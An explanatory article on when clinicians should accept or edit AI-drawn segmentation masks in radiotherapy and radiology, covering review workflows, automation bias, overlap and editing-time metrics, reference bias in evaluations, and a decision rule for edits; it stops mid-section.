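# When clinicians should edit or accept AI segmentation masks

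## What the reviewer of an AI mask is asked to do

Medical image segmentation means marking organs, tumours and other structures on a scan. A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of small volume elements, or voxels, and segmentation labels each voxel as part of a particular structure or as background. The voxels labelled as one structure form its mask, and the mask's outline is its contour. Clinicians used to draw contours by hand, slice by slice. In most British cancer centres, and many elsewhere, AI software now draws the first version. A clinician then accepts it, edits part of it, or discards it and starts again.

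Radiotherapy staff use masks to aim radiation at a tumour and to limit the dose to the healthy organs around it. Diagnostic radiologists use them to measure a tumour's volume and growth, follow its response to treatment, plan surgery, and estimate the amount of muscle or fat (Chupetlovska, Akinci D’Antonoli et al., 2025, *ESR Essentials*). Routine reports still often give only one or two diameters for a lesion, because measuring its volume by hand can take a radiologist anything from a few minutes to two and a half hours.

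### How software draws a mask

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) describes two methods. Older, atlas-based software holds 20 or more cases that clinicians have already contoured, warps them to fit the new scan and copies the contours across. A neural network produces new contours. Its developers train it on a large set of scans with a label on every voxel. The network predicts the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring the predictions closer to the actual labels.

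Many contouring networks are versions of the U-Net, a design that Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025) outline in *Contouring in transition*. The first half of the network shrinks the image in steps, so each remaining number summarises a larger region of the body. The second half enlarges this summary back to a full-size map of labels. Shrinking loses the exact position of edges, so "skip connections" carry fine detail straight from the first half to the second.

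A network trained this way reflects its training cases, including their contouring protocol, scan type and patient position. In *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a radiographer at an English centre that treats some patients face down reported that the software put the head of the femur outside the body and swapped left and right. Newer general-purpose models take a written prompt and segment many structures at once. Some vendors have begun to build parts of these models into planning systems, according to *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, but clinics are adopting them slowly.

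### Why some boundaries are clearer than others

Organs at risk are healthy organs that staff contour so that they can limit the dose there. Target volumes are the regions to treat. The gross tumour volume is the tumour visible on the scan. The clinical target volume adds tissue where microscopic disease is likely, and the planning target volume adds a margin for movement and error. *Cone beam computed tomography guided online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical Cancer* (Barten, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2026) reports on cervical cancer treatments in Amsterdam that used two clinical target volumes. The larger one includes the whole body of the uterus, the tissue beside it and 20 mm of vagina, and its planning margin is 10 mm towards the head and 7 mm in other directions.

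The wall of a full bladder is usually visible on a scan, but much of the edge of a clinical target volume is not. Clinicians draw that edge using a guideline and their judgement about where cancer cells may have spread, so two experts can see the same anatomy and draw different lines. Contours of some organs also depend on convention. For certain high-precision treatments of the spine, British centres contour the spinal cord itself as it appears on MRI, and for others, the bony canal around it.

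Lesions in diagnostic radiology have visible edges, but where those edges appear depends on how the scan is acquired and displayed. Chupetlovska and colleagues show a liver metastasis that measured 6.7 cm³ in one phase of contrast enhancement and 3.0 cm³ in a later one. A lung lesion in the same article measured 4.7 cm³ on a soft-tissue display setting and 10.8 cm³ on a lung setting. These are single examples chosen to illustrate the effect, but a reviewer who thinks a lesion mask is too big still has to know which phase and display setting it was based on before editing it. Readers generally agree more on large, well-defined organs than on small or irregular lesions.

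### One patient, from scan to treatment

NHS England commissioned an evaluation that followed 626 patients through eight radiotherapy departments, 399 of whom had AI contours. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) reports it in enough detail to trace a typical case.

After the patient's planning CT scan, the software contours the organs at risk, usually on the same day. When this was done by hand, it was finished a median of four days after the scan. A first reviewer then checks and edits the contours. In 43% of the AI cases this was a dosimetrist (a specialist in planning the dose), in 38% a clinical oncologist and in 14% a therapeutic radiographer. Oncologists had reviewed all the manual sets. Some departments add a second review. At least in the five centres that Baeza and colleagues studied,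 the oncologist still contours the tumour and signs off all contours and the plan. Roles differ in German-speaking countries, where about 70% of respondents to Vorbach and colleagues' survey said that physicians were responsible for contouring organs and 23% named radiation therapists. Under the British guidance, whoever approves a contour is responsible for its clinical use.

Once the contours are approved, staff design the beams, check the plan and treat the patient. The median time from scan to first treatment was 17 days with AI contours and 15 days without, but the difference was not significant. Departments had booked their review sessions in advance, so contours that were ready on the day of the scan had to wait, and both groups finished review at a median of seven days.

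Review also accounts for most of the remaining work. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, segmenting ten organs in head and neck cancer took 21.2 minutes by hand, 20 seconds with the software alone, and 9.25 minutes once a person had checked and adjusted the result.

First reviewers in the NHS evaluation judged that 15.9% of contour sets needed no edits, 64.4% needed minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. An oncologist interviewed by Baeza and colleagues estimated that about 75% need no edits. If the oncologist had single contours in mind, the two figures conflict less than they seem to, because a set needs editing if any organ in it does. For example, if each of ten organs had an independent 83% chance of needing no edits, only about 16% of sets would need none.

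### Review while the patient waits

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient, recontour the anatomy and adjust the plan at every session before they switch on the beam, so the whole pathway above has to fit into one appointment. Across 744 sessions in Amsterdam, the median appointment lasted 33 minutes. AI contouring took 1.4 minutes. Contour review took 10 minutes, the longest of the eight steps, and its duration also correlated most strongly with the length of the whole session (a correlation of 0.73).

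The Amsterdam reviewers first check the contours of the uterus, bladder and rectum, the "influencer" organs. The software uses these contours to carry the main target contour over from the planning scan, so an error in the bladder contour can cause an error in the target contour. The team's rule was to correct an influencer contour that was off by more than a few millimetres, and a target contour only where the deviation reached beyond the planning margin. Every patient needed some corrections. Barten and colleagues add that once staff were making adjustments, they often also corrected target contours that were still within the margin.

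Review time matters because the anatomy keeps moving. A radiographer told Baeza and colleagues that five more minutes of bladder filling can push the target away from its contour. In an Amsterdam study, part of the uterus lay outside the planning margin on the scan after treatment in 83 sessions, about 11%. The study does not show that slow review caused this, but the longer a reviewer spends perfecting a contour, the more out of date the scan becomes.

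Centres divide the work differently between radiation therapists and physicians. *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues, 2026) describes a German centre where a radiation therapist starts the contouring and radios a physician, who comes to the console to check it. The process took about 10 minutes from the start of the scan to the last correction. In Amsterdam, trained radiation therapists lead the sessions, with a doctor and a physicist on call.

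### The four outcomes, and calibrated reliance

Whatever the setting, a review can end in four ways.

| | The reviewer accepts the mask | The reviewer changes the mask |
|---|---|---|
| **The mask is good enough for its use** | Good mask kept, time saved | Good mask changed: over-correction or a needless edit |
| **The mask is not good enough** | Bad mask kept: under-correction | Bad mask improved, though part of the error may remain |

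Whether a mask is good enough depends on its purpose. The Royal College of Radiologists advises editing only where the change would affect the treatment plan, so the same 3 mm gap can matter in one patient and not in another. The table also fits parts of a mask better than a whole mask, because a reviewer may correct a kidney contour on two faulty slices, miss a third faulty slice, and trim a correct edge elsewhere.

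Calibrated reliance means accepting the model's output where it is good enough and changing it where it is not. Researchers who study AI advice in general call this appropriate reliance. They call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, terms reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

An acceptance rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is well calibrated. Suppose 80 of 100 masks are good enough. A perfectly calibrated reviewer accepts exactly those 80. A reviewer who accepts 80 at random has the same acceptance rate, but on average accepts 16 of the 20 bad masks and edits 16 good ones unnecessarily. Distinguishing the two reviewers requires measuring both the share of bad masks repaired and the share of good masks left alone.

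*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes a stricter scheme from earlier work on classification tasks, which also requires the person's own answer before the AI's advice appears. Without that first answer, it is unclear whether someone who agrees with the AI relied on it or reached the same view independently. Contour reviewers seldom draw their own version first, since that would use up the time the software saves. Routine records can therefore show that a reviewer accepted a bad mask, but they give little evidence of why.

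### Automation bias and anchoring

Two recurring explanations are automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, and anchoring, the pull of a starting value on the final judgement. Here the starting value is the contour already on the screen. The British guidance warns of both, and notes that automatic contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some errors hard to spot.

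Automation bias and anchoring can affect a reviewer's edits differently. Suppose the model's bladder contour stops 8 mm short of the top of the bladder. A reviewer with automation bias sees the bladder continue past the line but leaves the line there, assuming the software is right. An anchored reviewer moves the line up by only 4 mm. Counting edits would miss this second error, because the reviewer did change the contour. Anchoring should also occur with a colleague's draft, whereas automation bias depends on the draft coming from a machine.

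Heavy workloads, time pressure and complex tasks raise the risk of automation bias, especially among inexperienced radiologists, according to Chupetlovska and colleagues. The Royal College of Radiologists describes users as prone to automation bias but also as potentially sceptical of the technology. A sceptical reviewer may well change a good mask, which automation bias does not explain.

### How many clinics use these tools, and what staff think of them

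The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, which every UK cancer centre answered, found that 81% of centres use AI to contour tumours or organs at risk. Of those, 76% said it had reduced their workload. Overall AI use ranged from all centres in Wales to half of those in Northern Ireland. In diagnostic radiology, the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of departments use AI and 58% use it to help identify features on scans, but the 58% figure does not separate masks from other kinds of marking.

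Figures from other countries come from voluntary surveys. In summer 2024, 65.7% of Vorbach and colleagues' 163 respondents had AI contouring in routine use, and 92% of those users found it helpful, but only 12% of the people invited took part. Users were less enthusiastic about AI contouring of target volumes; of those whose software could draw them, 40% said this saved time. Nearly half of all respondents worried that trainees would learn less anatomy. In the United States, Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026, *ROECSG report*) recruited 80 respondents through a mailing list and a conference, and 60 of them used AI contouring.

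Surveys like these record attitudes such as trust, not how much people actually rely on AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a tired reviewer can accept a mask without trusting it much. Sohn and colleagues' respondents rated their trust in AI at 3.55 on a six-point scale, near the midpoint. Users' ratings did not differ detectably from those of non-users, but there were only 12 non-users.

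Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 staff, all of whom reported benefits from AI. One oncologist said the department could no longer do without it. Yet the staff described the software as a rather dim assistant that makes basic errors and needs supervision. They also said they review its contours exactly as they would review a colleague's, but the researchers did not compare this self-report with the contours the staff approved.

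## Measuring a mask and the effect of an edit

To check how well staff review AI contours, researchers need three masks of the same structure: the model's, the one the clinician approved, and a reference contour, which the study treats as correct. Comparing the model's mask with the reference shows how accurate the model was, and comparing it with the approved mask shows how much the clinician changed. Comparing all three shows which edits were right and which errors the clinician left in place.

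### How closely two masks agree

The most common measure of agreement is the Dice coefficient, which compares the overlap of two masks with their average size:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both masks) ÷ (voxels in mask A + voxels in mask B)

Dice ranges from 0, for masks with no voxel in common, to 1, for identical masks. The same boundary error lowers Dice much more for a small structure than for a large one. If a model draws a sphere 1 mm too small all the way round, Dice is 0.95 when the true sphere is 60 mm across and 0.68 when it is 10 mm across.

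Dice also doesn't show where the masks differ. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) points out that a model can score well and still misplace the boundary between a target volume and the organ beside it. *Auto-segmentation for total marrow irradiation* compared AI contours with the versions staff had edited. The stomach, rectum and bowel averaged a Dice above 0.9, but less than 70% of their surface lay within 1 mm of the edited contour.

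Surface Dice compares the outlines instead of the volumes:

Surface Dice = (surface of A within τ of B's surface + surface of B within τ of A's surface) ÷ (total surface of A + total surface of B)

The symbol τ is a tolerance in millimetres. Both undersized spheres score 0 with a tolerance of zero and 1 with a tolerance of 1 mm, so a surface Dice means little unless its tolerance is reported. Some researchers set the tolerance from inter-observer variation, which is how much experts' contours differ. *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems* (Doolan, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) cites values between 0.97 and 2.93 mm for organs in the head and neck. All gaps beyond the tolerance count the same, so with a tolerance of 3 mm, a stretch of outline lowers the score equally whether it is 4 mm or 40 mm off.

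The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, or HD95, is a distance in millimetres. Software measures the gap from every point on A's surface to the nearest point on B's surface and finds the distance below which 95% of those gaps fall. It then does the same from B to A:

HD95 = the larger of the two 95th-percentile distances

Both spheres have an HD95 of 1 mm. The plain Hausdorff distance is the largest gap, so a single stray voxel can determine it. HD95 avoids this by ignoring the largest 5% of gaps, but that can hide a real error. If a bladder contour is perfect except for a narrow 20 mm leak into the bowel that covers 3% of its surface, its HD95 is zero.

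Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving of automatic organ-at-risk segmentation*, introduced added path length, which estimates how much drawing a correction takes:

Added path length = length of the corrected outline that does not lie on the model's outline

For the two spheres, this is the whole outline on every slice. Contouring a slice that the model missed adds the full length of its outline. Deleting a slice that the model contoured by mistake adds nothing, since most software does that in one click. The measure does not show how far a line moved, so moving the same stretch of outline by 2 mm or by 20 mm adds a similar length.

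Added path length also depends on the tolerance. In *Automatic AI-based contouring of prostate MRI for online adaptive radiotherapy*, it dropped quickly as the researchers allowed larger gaps, with the biggest drop between 1 and 2 mm. This means that much of the outline was off by only 1 to 2 mm.

None of these measures accounts for what the contour will be used for. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (Tozuka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) tested a Japanese product on 69 patients, many chosen because they had implants or unusual anatomy. Four reviewers rated every organ, and an organ failed if at least two of them judged that it needed complete redrawing or that the software had not recognised it. All 34 prostates passed, although only 41% had a Dice above 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Of the 35 hearts, 11% failed even though all had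 a Dice above 0.8. In one patient, the rectal dose calculated from the AI contour was 4.25 Gy too low, so the treatment plan appeared to meet a dose limit that it broke when the team used the manual contour.

### Counting lesions

A scan may contain dozens of lesions, and a single overlap score for the whole scan mostly reflects the largest. Suppose a brain has one lesion of 5,000 voxels and five of 20 voxels each. A model that outlines the large lesion perfectly and misses the other five has a Dice of 0.99. Researchers therefore also count whole lesions:

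Lesion sensitivity = reference lesions that the model found ÷ all reference lesions

False positives = lesions in the model's mask that match no reference lesion

In this example, the model's sensitivity is one in six, or 17%, with no false positives. *Automated Detection of Multiple Sclerosis Lesions on 7-tesla MRI* (2026) combines counting with overlap in a "lesion-wise Dice", which is the sum of each lesion's Dice divided by the total number of found, missed and false lesions. Here it is also 0.17.

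Lesion count matters in multiple sclerosis, where neurologists look at how many lesions a patient has, whether new ones have appeared and whether old ones have grown. Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*, show two scans on which a widely used network reached a respectable Dice of about 0.78, but most of the lesions it missed were small. In early disease, small lesions may be the only ones present. A few false positives at that stage can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and an outline that is too large can make stable disease appear to be progressing.

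Lesion counts depend on what qualifies as a match, so sensitivities from papers with different rules are not comparable. *TimeLesSeg* (2026) requires only one shared voxel. *SegHeD+* (2024) follows a competition rule under which the model must cover at least 10% of the reference lesion, with an upper limit too. Basit and colleagues divide the number of voxels two lesions share by the number in their union, require a result above 0.35, and let each lesion match only one other. If a model marks 20 voxels inside a 100-voxel lesion, it has found the lesion under the one-voxel rule and met the 10% minimum. Under the 0.35 rule, it has missed the lesion, and its 20 voxels also count as a false positive.

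### Which measures track editing time

A department that buys software to save time needs a measure that predicts how long editing will take. Vaassen and colleagues timed one experienced technologist editing atlas-based and neural-network contours of six chest structures in 20 lung cancer patients. In *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations*, Kiser, Barman and colleagues (2021) timed a medical student correcting a network's outlines of the chest cavity on 329 scans. Both teams calculated how strongly each measure correlated with editing time. A correlation near 1 or −1 means that the measure tracks editing time closely, and one near 0 means that it hardly does. The correlations for Dice and surface Dice are negative because better agreement goes with less editing.

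| Correlation with editing time | Vaassen and colleagues | Kiser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added path length | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Surface Dice, no tolerance | −0.69 | −0.48 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.64 (largest gap per slice, averaged) | 0.20 (HD95) |
| Dice | −0.32 | −0.25 |

In the study by Vaassen and colleagues, two AI contours of the heart each had a Dice of 0.94 with their edited versions, but one needed 678 cm of new outline and took 3.6 minutes to edit, while the other needed 409 cm and took 3.1 minutes. The contour that took longer to edit had the smaller Hausdorff distance. Drawing either heart by hand took about four minutes, so editing saved little time.

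Adding a tolerance to surface Dice weakens its correlation with editing time. In the chest-cavity study, the correlation shrank from −0.48 to −0.23 when Kiser and colleagues ignored gaps of up to 4 mm, presumably because the student had spent time closing some of those gaps.

Other studies rank the measures differently. In *OSAIRIS*, Constantinou, Hoole, Wong and colleagues (2025) evaluated an open-source tool for the prostate and the head and neck, and found that the Hausdorff distance tracked editing time best, with a correlation of 0.70, ahead of Dice. In *Predicting the effort required to manually mend auto-segmentations*, He, Udupa and colleagues (2024) analysed seven structures that staff at three institutions had corrected. A version of the Hausdorff distance best predicted the effort for the heart and right lung, which are large and compact. Their new index did better for thin or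 small structures such as the spinal cord.

Part of the disagreement may come from the editing tools. Added path length assumes that people draw lines, but someone with a wide brush may fix a long stretch of outline in one stroke. The layout of the errors also affects the work needed. In an example from He and colleagues, two masks have the same Hausdorff distance, but one needs only a single click to delete an isolated blob. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) describes a measure intended to account for such differences. It counts the separate regions a person must fix and the control points needed to redraw them, with deletions and additions counted separately. Added path length has good support as a predictor of editing time on chest CT, but both studies behind that finding timed only one person. A department that edits other organs with other tools should time a few of its own cases before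 relying on it, and Vaassen and colleagues suggest using five to ten patients.

Predicting the share of time saved is harder. The correlation with added path length fell to −0.38, because the saving also depends on how long the structure takes to draw by hand. For example, planning software could outline lungs almost automatically, so even small edits to an AI lung contour used up much of the possible saving. In the worst case, editing an atlas-based contour took more than four times as long as drawing the structure by hand.

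Editing time also includes time spent inspecting the mask. Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, timed physicians in Munich who corrected nine organs in each of 11 patients. For the left bronchial tree, the median correction needed 6 mm of new outline, ignoring gaps of up to 3 mm, but took 86 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for drawing the organ by hand in a comparison group. Inspection and very small edits probably account for most of that time. For most organs, correction time correlated only weakly with any measure, although 11 patients are too few to rule out a moderate link.

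### Splitting an edit into its parts

A reviewer can spend a long time on a mask without improving it. To measure what the editing achieved, call the model's mask M, the final mask F and the reference R. The model's errors are the voxels where M and R differ, and the reviewer's edits are the voxels where M and F differ. Since a voxel is either inside the structure or outside it, changing a wrong voxel always makes it right, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. Every error or edit therefore falls into one of these groups:

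- Corrected: an error that the reviewer edited.
- Missed: an error that the reviewer did not edit.
- New error: an edit to a voxel that was already right.

These groups give a rate for each fault:

Under-correction = missed ÷ errors

Over-correction = new errors ÷ edits

The number of errors in the final mask equals the number in the original mask, minus those the reviewer corrected, plus those the reviewer introduced. A score for the final mask alone reflects only the balance between corrections and new errors, so very different reviewers can get the same score.

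Suppose M and R contain 1,000 voxels each, and M leaves out 100 voxels that belong to the organ and includes 100 that do not. The masks share 900 voxels, so Dice is 0.90, and M has 200 errors. Reader A changes 120 voxels, 80 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Reader B changes 40, all correctly. Each reader adds as many voxels as they remove, so both final masks also contain 1,000 voxels.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
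|---|---|---|
| Edits | 120 | 40 |
| Corrected | 80 | 40 |
| Missed | 120 | 160 |
| New errors | 40 | 0 |
| Errors left in the final mask | 160 | 160 |
| Dice, final mask and reference | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dice, model's mask and final mask | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Under-correction | 60% | 80% |
| Over-correction | 33% | 0% |

Both readers raise Dice from 0.90 to 0.92, but Reader A should leave more of the correct boundary alone, and Reader B should look harder for errors. The Dice between the model's mask and the final mask shows that A changed more, but not that a third of A's changes were wrong. A reader who made 120 changes, all correct, would have the same model-to-final Dice of 0.94 but would end with 0.96 against the reference.

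A study can work out the split without mapping every voxel, as long as it counts the differences between all three pairs of masks for the same patient:

Corrected = (errors + edits − errors left in the final mask) ÷ 2

For Reader A, this is (200 + 120 − 160) ÷ 2, or 80.

The split also applies to boundaries that a reviewer moves too little or too far. The anchored reviewer in the earlier example, who moved a bladder contour by 4 mm instead of 8 mm, under-corrected it by about 50%. A reviewer who moves it by 10 mm corrects the whole error but adds a 2 mm strip of new error, so about 20% of the edit is over-correction. For lesion masks, researchers can count whole lesions in the same way. A reviewer who deletes one of two false lesions and a real one has corrected one error, missed one and added one.

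Both rates should be reported with the raw counts. If a mask has no errors and the reviewer changes ten voxels, over-correction is 100%, although the change hardly matters. The split also gives every voxel equal weight, so trimming a fraction of a millimetre from a long boundary can count for more than losing a small lymph node. An edit can be right and still too small to affect treatment, so needless edits can fall in either the corrected group or the new-error group.

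### When the reference began as the model's mask

The split works only if the reference is independent of the model. Drawing references from scratch is slow, so some studies use the contours the hospital approved for treatment. Where clinicians already use AI, those contours may have started as the model's output.

In the extreme case, the approved mask is itself the reference, so R and F are identical and the errors and the edits are the same voxels. Under-correction and over-correction are then both zero however careless the reviewer was, and the model's accuracy score measures how little the reviewer changed. The model in the example has a Dice of 0.90 against the independent reference, 0.94 against Reader A's final mask, 0.98 against Reader B's, and 1.00 against that of a reviewer who accepts everything.

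Having a different expert create the reference by editing the model's mask reduces this bias but does not remove it. If that expert overlooks 50 of the model's 200 wrong voxels, the study counts those 50 as correct. It then scores a reviewer's fixes to them as new errors, while a reviewer who leaves them unchanged is not penalized.

The Munich study suggests how large the effect can be. Against hand-drawn contours, Delopoulos and colleagues' models had median Dice scores of 0.59 for the windpipe, 0.66 for the left bronchial tree and 0.58 for the right. In 11 later patients, whose physicians edited the output of the same models, the scores against the edited contours were 0.88, 0.82 and 0.83. The researchers think physicians probably followed the AI contours more closely where these organs were far from the tumour, which may have been a sensible use of their time. They also note that the hand-drawn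 contours varied in style, for instance in how far down the airways they went. Either way, the higher scores reflect how much the physicians changed and are weak evidence of accuracy.

An experiment on a different task suggests that the reference can also change conclusions about the people using the AI. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary-school students to say whether knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without help from an AI model. The model was trained on labels from a public image collection. When the researchers scored the students against labels from that collection, AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, which was statistically significant. They then had one radiologist and two trainees grade the images without seeing the labels. When they scored the students against this panel's grades, on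 the 27 images it could classify, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant.

This experiment provides limited evidence because the students were not clinicians and drew no masks. The panel members also often disagreed with one another, and the second comparison used about half as many images, which made a real gain harder to detect. But most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 images that the panel found indeterminate, where a student could score a point just by agreeing with a model trained on the same labels.

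Doolan and colleagues used a more independent reference in their test of five commercial products. An oncologist drew each organ by hand and, at least six weeks later, edited the AI contours without seeing those drawings. Editing brought the contours closer to the hand-drawn ones, raising Dice for the organs of breast cancer patients by 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the product. This design supplies all three masks that the split requires. Its weakness is that the reference reflects one person's habits, and a consensus of several experts would reduce their influence.

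### The Beijing rectal cancer study

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, examined how approved contours changed after a Beijing cancer hospital adopted AI. The hospital's oncologists drew all contours by hand until May 2018, when they began to edit the output of a neural network. A newer network replaced it in December 2024. The researchers took 50 patients from each period. They ran the first network on the scans from before May 2018 to compare its output with contours drawn by oncologists who had never seen that output.

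For organs at risk, the average Dice between the first network's output and the approved contours was 0.80 when oncologists drew by hand and 0.88 when they edited the network's output. The network was the same and the two groups of patients were similar, so the approved contours had probably moved towards the network's version. For the clinical target volume, the change in Dice from 0.87 to 0.88 was not significant.

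This result shows that the software influenced the contours, but not whether it made them better or worse. Oncologists may have accepted errors they would not have made themselves. They may also have left small differences that had no effect on treatment, or adopted the network's more consistent endpoints for loops of bowel. Distinguishing these possibilities would require an independent reference, which this part of the study did not have. The small change for the target volume could mean that oncologists relied on the network less there, or that its target contours were already similar to theirs.

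After the hospital switched to the second network, Dice between the AI output and the approved contours rose again, to 0.95 for organs and 0.93 for the target. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to better contours, but Dice would also rise if clinicians relied more on the AI. They did not report running the second network on the hand-drawn group to check. Blinded ratings do provide other evidence of improvement. Two senior oncologists rated unedited contours for 21 patients without knowing which network had drawn them, and gave the second network an average of 4.02 out of 5, against 3.26 for the first.

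The study's failure rates have a similar weakness, because they would not include a gross error that an oncologist had overlooked. The researchers counted a failure when the Dice with the approved contour was unusually low, and an overlooked error would not have lowered it. The average failure rate fell from 3.30% with the first network to 0.64% with the second.

Six oncologists, working in pairs, tested three methods on the same 21 patients. For each patient, one pair drew the mask by hand, another edited the first network's output, and the third edited the second network's. No oncologist saw the same patient twice.

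| | By hand | Editing the first network | Editing the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (minutes) | 41.2 | 21.7 | 17.0 |
| Dice with the reference, target volume | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Dice with the reference, organs | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Dice between the two oncologists, target volume | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Dice between the two oncologists, organs | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

On these figures, editing was faster, more accurate and more consistent than drawing by hand. But the accuracy result depends on where the reference contours came from. The reference, which Wang and colleagues describe as an expert consensus, consisted of the final contours from the hospital's normal review process, which began with AI output from May 2018 onwards. The article gives no treatment dates for the 21 patients, so some or all of the reference contours may have been AI-assisted. If they were,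 the oncologists who edited AI contours had an advantage over those who drew by hand, and the accuracy gains of 0.03 for the target and 0.07 for organs are probably too high.

Higher agreement between the oncologists does not show that their masks are more accurate. Two people who start from the same mask and change little will agree closely even if the mask is wrong. In one prostate study, agreement rose while accuracy fell.

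Neither the times nor the blinded ratings of the final contours depend on the reference. The two senior oncologists rated 125 of the 126 final contour sets at least 4 out of 5. Each method produced 42 sets, so at least 41 of the 42 hand-drawn sets scored that high. By that measure, drawing by hand and editing AI output gave similarly acceptable contours, and the software's clearest benefit was saving about 20 minutes or more per patient.

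## Deciding which differences are worth editing

Reviewers often would have drawn a contour slightly differently from the model. Some of these differences affect the patient's treatment, but many do not, and reviewers don't have time to edit them all.

### A rule for one stretch of boundary

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the reviewer's boundary is better than the model's
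- b, the benefit of the edit if it is better
- h, the harm of the edit if it is not
- c, the cost of the time it takes

Editing pays on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm plus the cost:

p × b > (1 − p) × h + c

Solving for p gives the confidence a reviewer needs before editing:

p > (c + h) ÷ (b + h)

The examples below use made-up units in which an ordinary edit costs 1.

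| Situation | b | h | c | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Far from the target | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Near the target, slow edit | 10 | 4 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Near the target, wrong edit does as much harm as a right one does good | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |

Far from the target, no edit is worth making, because p would have to exceed 1. This happens whenever the time spent editing is worth at least as much as the edit could gain, however sure the reviewer is.

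With the threshold at 0.36, a reviewer should sometimes edit even when the model is more likely to be right. Suppose the model may have left out a strip of spinal cord beside a tumour. Adding the strip lets the plan protect it if the reviewer is right. If the reviewer is wrong, the plan protects a little tissue that didn't need it and may give the tumour a lower dose. When a wrong edit would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold is always above 0.5.

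Some clinicians describe weighing the same things, though nobody works out these numbers slice by slice. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric accuracy and time efficiency evaluation of a deep learning auto-segmentation system*, studied 50 head and neck cancer patients in Taiwan. The oncologists chose which errors to correct by considering how far the organ was from the high-dose region and how severe a complication could be. The model often left out the upper part of the jawbone, and its jawbone contours had an average Dice of only 0.41 with the ones the same oncologists drew by hand. Editing raised this only to 0.42, so the oncologists had left the error almost untouched. That may well have been sensible, but the researchers did not calculate doses to check.

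### When the reviewer is likely to be right

Inter-observer variation gives a rough guide to p. If the model's contour differs from the reviewer's by no more than a second expert's would, the reviewer has little reason to put p far above 0.5. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 studies of how much observers differ after editing automatic contours. In one of these studies, by Palazzo and colleagues, two experienced oncologists contoured 20 prostate cancer patients.

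| Dice between the two oncologists | Drawn by hand | Edited from the same AI contour |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Prostate | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Rectum | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Seminal vesicles | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Heads of the femurs | 0.65 | 0.97 |

The hand-drawn column is the better source for a tolerance, because starting from the same contour makes the two oncologists' results more alike. Judged by that column, a difference that would be unusual for a bladder is ordinary for the seminal vesicles.

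Manual contours agreed least on the femurs, although bone is easy to see on CT. The oncologists presumably disagreed about how far down the bone to contour, which a written protocol can settle. Where the protocol is explicit, p is close to 1 for a reviewer who follows it and close to 0 for one who follows a personal habit. The model may have learned a different convention. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025) found large distances between spinal cord contours in a Norwegian hospital and thought the likely cause was a different definition of the border between the brainstem and the cord. Moving that border to match the local protocol is correct, but it matters only if the dose limits for the two organs lead to different plans.

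Inter-observer variation can also be too loose a tolerance, because it includes mistakes and departures from the protocol. An abstract in the congress book of the European radiotherapy society (ESTRO, 2026) reported that the ranges of uncertainty clinicians defined for lymph node regions were narrower than the inter-observer variation.

A reviewer's strongest reason to edit is often information that the model lacks. *Validation of different automated segmentation models for target volume contouring* (Meixner, Glogauer and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial products that followed a European contouring guideline on 50 breast cancer patients in Heidelberg. In ten patients, the planning scan showed abnormalities that called for small departures from the guideline, so a contour that followed it could still be wrong. In four of these ten, the oncologists enlarged the target, for example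 to take in suspicious lymph nodes above the collarbone.

### How a contour difference changes the dose

The benefit of an edit depends heavily on where the boundary lies in the dose distribution. Around a target, the dose can fall steeply over a few millimetres. Moving an organ's boundary across this slope changes the measured dose to the organ more than the same move would in a region of even dose, where the effect is small.

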